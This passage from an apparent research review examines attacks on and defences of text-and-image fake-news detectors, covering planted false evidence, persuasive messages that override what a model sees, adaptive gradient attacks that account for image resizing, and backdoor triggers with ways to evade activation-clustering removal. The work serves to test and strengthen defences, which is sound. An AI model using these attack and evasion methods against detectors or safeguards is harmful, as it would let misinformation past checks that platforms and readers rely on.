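| LEMMA | 92.8% | 82.8% | 74.5% |

GPT-4o-mini, CMIE and SNIFFER accepted invented stories slightly more often than true reports that had also gone through an AI model, so their verdicts were almost useless for identifying true posts, at least in this setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at distinguishing true reports from invented stories, but it still rejected more than half of the true reports.

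The likely reason is that the original fakes are mismatches between picture and text, and an invented story has no such mismatch. One invented caption said that Trump had praised a convention speech by Cruz, and FLUX.1 generated a picture of a crowd at a political event. SNIFFER gave the match between picture and text a high score, found a page title about a big crowd, and classified the pair as not misinformation, although a crowd is no evidence that Trump praised the speech.

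These results aren't a before-and-after comparison, because each invented story is a different fake from the mismatched post it replaces. The annotators also didn't check this category, so the "fake" label depends on GPT-4o having followed an instruction to write something false. An occasional invented caption may be true or too vague to judge.

### False evidence

Li and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker gets false material into the search results. They used GPT-4o to write one item that contradicted a true caption or supported a false one, and added it to the five items the search had returned. All posts in this test already had AI variants of their pictures.

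| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy with false evidence | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 44.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 66.7% | 5.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7% | 37.2% | 26.5 |
| CMIE | 72.4% | 66.8% | 5.6 |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% | 70.3% | 3.2 |
| LEMMA | 68.9% | 41.9% | 27.0 |

Three detectors scored below 50% on these posts, which were half real and half fake, so the false evidence was leading them to the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini classified only 3.3% of the real posts as real. The caption of one fake post named the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson and his winning horse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet initially described the link between the picture and the caption as apparently fabricated, but reported no obvious contradiction after the researchers added a false title about Henderson's victory.

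According to the paper, systems designed for the task, "such as CMIE and LEMMA", are more stable because they filter and interpret evidence. CMIE fits this description, but LEMMA lost more accuracy than any other detector. A mistake in the preprint may explain the contradiction. Its main table for this test repeats the results for AI variants, in which LEMMA lost only 10.7 points. The conference version corrects the table but keeps the sentence about LEMMA.

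The researchers put the false item directly into the list, so these figures measure the damage it does once it is there, not how easily an attacker could get it into real search results. The AI variants had also made the other evidence worse. A detector might have resisted one false item more easily if it had found several accurate pages about an original photograph.

False images can mislead retrieval systems too. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put misleading images into collections of about 30,000 entries without altering any of the accompanying text. The attack succeeded 40.16% to 65.40% of the time across six models, and these rates include the retrieval step that DriftBench skipped. The tests used general retrieval systems, not fake-news detectors.

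### Can text override what the model sees?

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive text could make an LVLM give a wrong answer about a picture. Of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, they kept the 920 that all 11 models answered correctly. For each, they chose a plausible wrong answer and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write messages arguing for it. One question was about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird was flying, but the messages claimed it was sitting.

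After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy after one message, averaged over four styles of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3% |

Messages that gave seemingly logical reasons lowered accuracy the most on average, to 43.5%. GPT-4o was an exception, keeping 79.6% accuracy against these arguments but only 26.4% against a message that simply insisted on the wrong answer. Further rounds of persuasion lowered accuracy more slowly than the first.

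This result seems to conflict with the finding that detectors rely mainly on images, and with DriftBench, where rewording barely mattered, because the tests change different things. A reworded caption makes the same claim, so a detector that understands it should give the same verdict. The persuasive messages contradict the picture and tell the model what to conclude. An LVLM can follow arguments and instructions, including bad ones, whereas the small classifiers in the 2022 evaluation had no way to follow an argument of this kind.

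A model can therefore be sensitive to changes in a picture and still give too much weight to a false statement about it. In a detector with retrieval, such a statement could come from the post or a web page. The false title about Henderson had a similar effect to the messages about the bird, even though the title wasn't addressed to the model.

We don't yet know how often a persuasive caption would fool a fake-news detector. Zhang and colleagues placed their messages in a conversation, and models may respond differently to a user's statements than to a caption they have to check. They also turned off the models' thinking mode. Leaving it on might have helped the models detect the contradiction.

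### What do tests on models from 2026 add?

Newer models have replaced the general-purpose ones in DriftBench, and no one appears to have repeated the benchmark on models released in 2026. The closest test is in *EviScene*, where the detector must decide whether the facts support or refute what each of 1,527 test images depicts. Of the 377 supported images, 233 are AI-made, so a model that tends to label AI-made images as refuted will raise many false alarms. The table shows results without search.

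| Model | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.58% | 72.17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.62% | 79.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.76% | 74.61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.65% | 96.52% |
| GLM-4.6V | 95.49% | 24.43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same kind of error as GPT-4o-mini in DriftBench, rejecting most of the images it should have accepted. GLM-4.6V made the opposite error. So newer models don't all fail in the same direction, and a designer who replaces one with another could end up with missed fakes instead of false alarms.

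Wang and colleagues also gave some of the models tools to search the web and compare pictures. With these tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 84.35% of the supported images, but Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 29.71%, almost the same as before. The tools did much more to help the models justify their answers. GPT-5.5 gave a correct verdict with sufficient evidence for 3.67% of images without the tools and 50.49% with them. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the evidence was sufficient, so these percentages depend partly on its accuracy.

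The images in this test have no captions and don't include matched pairs of an original photograph and its AI variant, so the results can't show whether newer models would lose less accuracy than GPT-4o-mini did when the picture changed. The test also didn't include planted false evidence, and the researchers blocked fact-checking sites, which a real detector might use. Testing current models on DriftBench's matched posts and false evidence would be a fairly simple way to fill this gap.

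## Do the defences work, and how should they be tested?

Chen and colleagues conclude that their three simple defences can make text-and-image detectors more robust, but they tested each defence against an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

That is the best case for the defender, because a platform has to choose its defence before the attack comes, and an attacker can then look for a way around it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke published defences with attacks tailored to them, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made adaptive attacks a basic requirement for testing any defence.

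### Resizing the picture

Chen and colleagues altered pictures of about 400 by 600 pixels at ε = 0.1, then shrank them to 224 by 224 for testing. They report that accuracy rose by more than 30%. If they mean percentage points, the detectors went from about 30% to above 60%.

Shrinking a 400 by 600 picture to 224 by 224 merges neighbouring pixels, with each new pixel replacing about 4.8 old ones. If the software averages the old pixels and the noise raises some while lowering others, much of the noise cancels out. If the noise changes each pixel by 0.1, up or down at random, the change would typically shrink to about 0.046 after averaging.

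The attack did almost as much damage at ε = 0.01 as at 0.1, so weaker noise can't be the whole explanation. Either shrinking also disrupted the pattern that made the noise effective, or something else in the test changed.

There is a good candidate for that something else. Chen and colleagues say they resize every image to 224 by 224 before giving it to VGG19, so the "undefended" detectors should already have been shrinking the pictures. What the defence added depends on the resolution at which the researchers computed the attack:

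- If they computed the noise on the 224 by 224 version, there was nothing left to shrink. They would have had to enlarge the altered picture and shrink it again, which blurs the noise a little.
- If they computed the noise on the full-size picture and tested the undefended detectors at that size, the detectors were working with larger pictures than they had seen in training. Part of the original fall in accuracy could then be due to the size, and resizing would simply have restored normal conditions.

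Running unaltered pictures through the detectors at both sizes would show how much of the recovery had anything to do with the attack.

### How an attacker can plan for the resize

Even if the recovery was real, an attacker who knows about the resize can include it in the calculation. Most resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, with fixed weights. If A is the table of those weights, the small picture is A·I, and the detector's loss is J(A·I, y). The chain rule gives the gradient for the full-size picture:

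∇_I J(A·I, y) = Aᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient for the small picture, which the attacker gets from the detector as usual. Multiplying by Aᵀ passes each new pixel's gradient back to the old pixels that went into it. The attacker then applies FGSM as before:

I′ = I + ε · sign(Aᵀ · g)

Suppose one new pixel is the average of four old ones, and raising its value would increase the loss. Each old pixel receives a quarter of the new pixel's gradient, so all four gradients have the same sign.

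| How the attacker computed the noise | Change to the four old pixels | Change to the new pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the resize (one possible pattern) | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0 |
| Including the resize | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.1 |

In this simple case, shrinking the altered picture produces exactly what FGSM would have made at 224 by 224 with the same ε, so the resize gives no protection. Chen and colleagues didn't run this attack, so their result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know or guess that the detector resizes its input. An attacker could easily guess this, since VGG19 normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

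### Would a random change be safer?

A defender could instead make the processing unpredictable, for example by adding new random noise to each picture before the model receives it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested this on LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder. The noise barely affected ordinary pictures but moved the features of attacked pictures back towards those of the originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71.

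The researchers then gave the attacker more information. Their attack averaged its loss over many noisy copies of the picture (expectation over transformation) to find changes that work whatever the random noise is. The defence worked well against this attack, raising LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. But it did not improve scores against a fully white-box adaptive attacker. The researchers therefore recommend noise only as a practical defence against someone who has the model's weights but doesn't know exactly how pictures are processed before they reach the model.

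The same study retested an even simpler defence, which adds a warning to the prompt that the picture might be adversarial. Earlier work found that changing the prompt helped, but it used a weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, prompt changes made very little difference to the standard model.

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training gives a detector altered posts with their correct labels, so that it learns to classify them anyway. In its full form, it repeatedly searches for the most damaging change and then adjusts the detector to withstand it:

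minimise over θ: the average of max J(T + δ, I, y; θ), with δ within the budget

θ stands for the detector's weights, T for the numbers that represent the text, and δ for the change to those numbers. The search has to use the current weights, because noise that fooled an earlier version of the detector may not fool the retrained one.

Chen and colleagues trained all five detectors on ordinary Twitter posts together with 1,000 altered ones, for 20 passes through the data. To make the altered posts, they used FGSM to change the text vectors, with a perturbation of 0.1, and left the pictures unchanged. The training helped EANN and MVAE, the two detectors that had been sensitive to text attacks, but the other three had little to gain.

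This version of FGSM shifts the word vectors directly, so its altered examples usually aren't texts that anyone could post. A detector that learns to ignore small shifts in its word vectors may still fail when a misspelling replaces a word's vector with a very different one. To show that the defence works against real posts, the researchers would have to attack the retrained detectors with new misspellings and word replacements, chosen using the retrained weights. They don't report such a test, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to defend against attacks that aren't known in advance.

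The choice of text is also odd, because image attacks had done far more damage. Chen and colleagues didn't try adversarial training on images.

### Does training against one attack help with others?

Results on text-only detectors are mixed. *MANTIS* (2026) warns that robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Its benchmark rewrites each news item in three ways, changing the writing style, the emotional expression or the way the item is framed for sharing, while keeping the core claim. For each item, the method trains the detector on the original and whichever rewrite is hardest for it at that point in training. This is the worst-case search from the formula above, but over a short list of fluent rewrites instead of arbitrary changes to word vectors, so every example is something a person could publish.

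*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* reports a more encouraging result for AdSent, a detector trained on articles with altered emotional tone. The researchers tested it on a style attack in which real news was rewritten as tabloid stories and fake news as mainstream reports. AdSent remained effective and outperformed SheepDog, a detector designed for style attacks.

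These findings are compatible. A tabloid rewrite usually changes the emotional tone as well as the style, so training a detector on changes to one could easily help it handle changes to the other. Misspellings and swapped characters have much less in common with either. A designer who claims general robustness needs to test the detector on different kinds of attack from the one used in training, not just stronger or weaker versions of it.

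### Removing marked training posts

Activation clustering is a defence against backdoors. The defender runs the training posts through the trained detector and records the activations, which are the numbers in one of its last layers. A post that the detector labels "real" because of a trigger should produce different activations from one labelled "real" because of its content. A clustering program then splits the posts under each label into two groups, and the defender removes the group that looks suspicious and retrains the detector.

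Chen and colleagues applied this to BDANN with the 13-pixel trigger. When 10% of the training examples carried the trigger, accuracy after the defence reached 88.43%, almost the same as a clean detector's. They don't report how many marked posts the method found, how many unmarked posts it removed by mistake, or how often the trigger still worked. The last of these can't be inferred from overall accuracy.

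They singled out the 10% setting as an exception, where the trigger lowered accuracy more than expected. It is also the easiest setting for the defence, because a common rule is to treat the smaller group as suspicious, and marked posts are still a minority. The table is based on Boididou and colleagues' count of 7,032 fake and 5,008 real training tweets, and on the assumption that the developer marks tweets at random and labels all the marked ones "real".

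| Share of all training tweets marked | Marked share of the tweets labelled "real" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 85% |

At about 30% and above, removing the smaller group would delete the clean posts and keep the poisoned ones. A defender could use a different rule, but would need another way to tell which group is poisoned.

A more basic problem is that the defender needs the poisoned data. A malicious developer could supply the backdoored detector with a clean copy of the training file, and the clustering program would find no marked posts. The defence is better suited to a platform that trains its own detector on posts from untrusted sources. Even then, an adaptive attacker could try to design marked posts whose activations resemble those of ordinary real posts.

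### MADSL: a drop of only 1.1 points

Some newer detectors have a built-in defence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one, MADSL, in *Fake news detection with GAN-augmented contrastive learning and multimodal attention*. Like EANN, it uses a TextCNN, VGG19 and an event classifier. Its additions include attention between text and image and a training step that groups posts with the same label together. About one in five examples in that step contains adversarial noise.

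The main robustness claim is that MADSL's accuracy fell from 85.3% on clean Weibo data to 84.2% under attack, while a version trained without the noise fell to 46.3%. On clean Twitter data, MADSL's accuracy was 75.9%.

Wu and colleagues trained and tested MADSL against the same attack, PGD with ten steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, so their test shows that MADSL resists the attack it was trained on. By contrast, *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025), which covers other multimodal tasks, trained its models at an attack strength of 0.01 and tested them at 0.2 and 0.5.

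It's also unclear what the attack changed. Wu and colleagues describe the test noise as imperceptible to people, which suggests that they altered pixels. But they describe the training step as applying PGD to "multimodal features", the numbers the encoders output. If the test did the same, it bypassed VGG19, and its results don't show how the detector handles altered pictures. A budget of 4/255 would also have no obvious meaning for features, which don't run from 0 to 1 like colour values.

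If the attack did change pixels, the result is surprising, because MADSL keeps VGG19's weights fixed and the layers after it would have to correct almost all the damage to the image features. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* similarly trained the later parts of LLaVA on attacked pictures while leaving the standard CLIP encoder unchanged. The average captioning score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and under a strong attack the model still scored zero. LLaVA is a very different model, and that attack used twice the budget, but the LLaVA result is a good reason to test MADSL harder.

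The result for undefended MADSL also suggests that the attack may have been weak. Chen and colleagues brought five VGG19-based detectors down to about 30% on Weibo with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.01, whereas ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 (0.016) left undefended MADSL at 46.3%. MADSL's attention mechanism might explain the difference, or the two studies might measure ε on different scales. Running both attacks on the same detector would settle the question.

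MADSL's published precision and recall give a rough count of the errors in each direction. The Weibo test set has 884 fake posts and 524 real ones. Under attack, MADSL accepted about 184 fake posts, up from 172, and flagged about 60 real ones, up from 57. These counts imply a clean accuracy of about 84%, slightly below the stated 85.3%, but the drop is still 1.1 points. So this attack had little effect in either direction. A more convincing test would compute the pixel attack through the whole detector, with more steps and several budgets, and would also alter the text.

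### Noise without an attacker

In *MM-FusionNet*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that uses a small network, called a gate, to set the weights given to the text and the image of each post. They argue that the gate makes the detector more robust to noise and adversarial inputs. They tested robustness by adding random noise to the text or image features, or by removing one input.

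| Condition | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Both inputs intact | 0.938 |
| Noise on image features | 0.933 |
| Noise on text features | 0.927 |
| Image missing | 0.919 |
| Text missing | 0.887 |

This is a useful test of how the detector handles poor data, but it involves no adversary, and random noise usually does much less damage than noise designed to mislead. In the bottom two rows, removing the image lowers the score by only 0.019, so noise that merely hid the image's information couldn't be expected to lower it much more. An adversarial image can do more damage than a missing one because it can supply evidence for the wrong label.

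The gate could give an attacker another target. He and colleagues compute its weights from the text and image features, so an attacker with access to the gradients could look for pixel changes that shift weight from the text to the altered image. Testing for this would require attacking the whole detector, including the gate.

### Image encoders trained on attacked pictures

The best evidence that a defence can survive strong attacks comes from image encoders trained on adversarial images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* put several of these encoders into LLaVA. One, FARE, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images but kept close enough to the original to replace it in existing models. Another, AdvXLCLIP-L, was trained on adversarial images and their captions at a much larger scale. The table shows averages over two captioning and four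 question-answering datasets. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions: no attack | Captions: standard attack | Captions: stronger attack | Questions: no attack | Questions: stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

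FARE's captioning score under the standard attack was three times its score under the stronger one, although both attacks could change the pictures by the same amount. Anyone who had run only the standard attack would have greatly overestimated FARE's robustness.

Adversarial training changes the model's weights and adds no separate processing step for an attacker to get around, so a strong white-box attack on the finished model already takes the defence into account. The AdvXLCLIP-L results are real progress by this standard, but even the most robust version lost more than half of its captioning score and almost 40% of its accuracy in answering questions.

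Training an encoder this way can also make a model worse at reading text in images. On questions about text in unaltered pictures, LLaVA's accuracy was 42.9% with standard CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 21.0% with AdvXL-H, a related encoder that researchers had further trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Many misleading posts are screenshots or pictures of documents, so a detector that can't read them may become more robust to noise but miss more of the ordinary fakes.

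None of these tests used a fake-news detector. A designer could replace VGG19 or CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L and repeat the image attacks on the complete detector. There is little reason to expect the replacement to help against the AI variants in DriftBench, which replace the whole picture rather than making only small changes in colour.

### A test protocol

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey of attacks on systems that check claims, notes that the field still lacks a universal benchmark for robustness. It also finds that studies have rarely examined whether people notice the attacks, and it leaves attacks across text and images to future work.

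A good protocol should also give a detector no credit when an attack happens to correct its mistake. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* counts an example as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

Repeated runs are important when the claimed effects are small. MADSL's drop of 1.1 points is about 15 of 1,408 posts, and retraining the detector from a different random start could easily change that many verdicts. Researchers should report the spread of results over several runs for both the detector and the attack.

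The table lists eight requirements and shows how far the 2022 evaluation and DriftBench meet them. DriftBench was designed to measure the effect of AI-made changes, not to test a defence, so there was less reason to include an adaptive attack.

| Requirement | What to do | 2022 evaluation | DriftBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker grid | Vary the attacker's knowledge for both text and images | Partly: gradients for every test-time image attack, no queries to the target | Partly: AI rewrites and false evidence, no gradients or queries |
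| Labels survive | Ask people whether altered posts are still real or fake | No | Partly: people checked 160 items, but no invented stories |
| Budget curve | Increase each budget from zero until accuracy stops falling | Partly: three values of ε for images | No |
| Adaptive attack | Include the defence in the attack | No | No |
| Joint attack at matched cost | Compare text, image and joint attacks that people notice equally often | Partly: joint attack, unmatched costs | Partly: joint changes, unmatched costs |
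| Errors by direction | Report missed fakes and false alarms separately | Partly: only when swapping texts and images | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Repeat training and attacks, and report the spread | No | No: single figures |
| Second dataset | Repeat the tests on posts from another source | Partly: Twitter and Weibo for separate attacks, only Twitter for joint attacks and backdoors | No: all items start from NewsCLIPpings |
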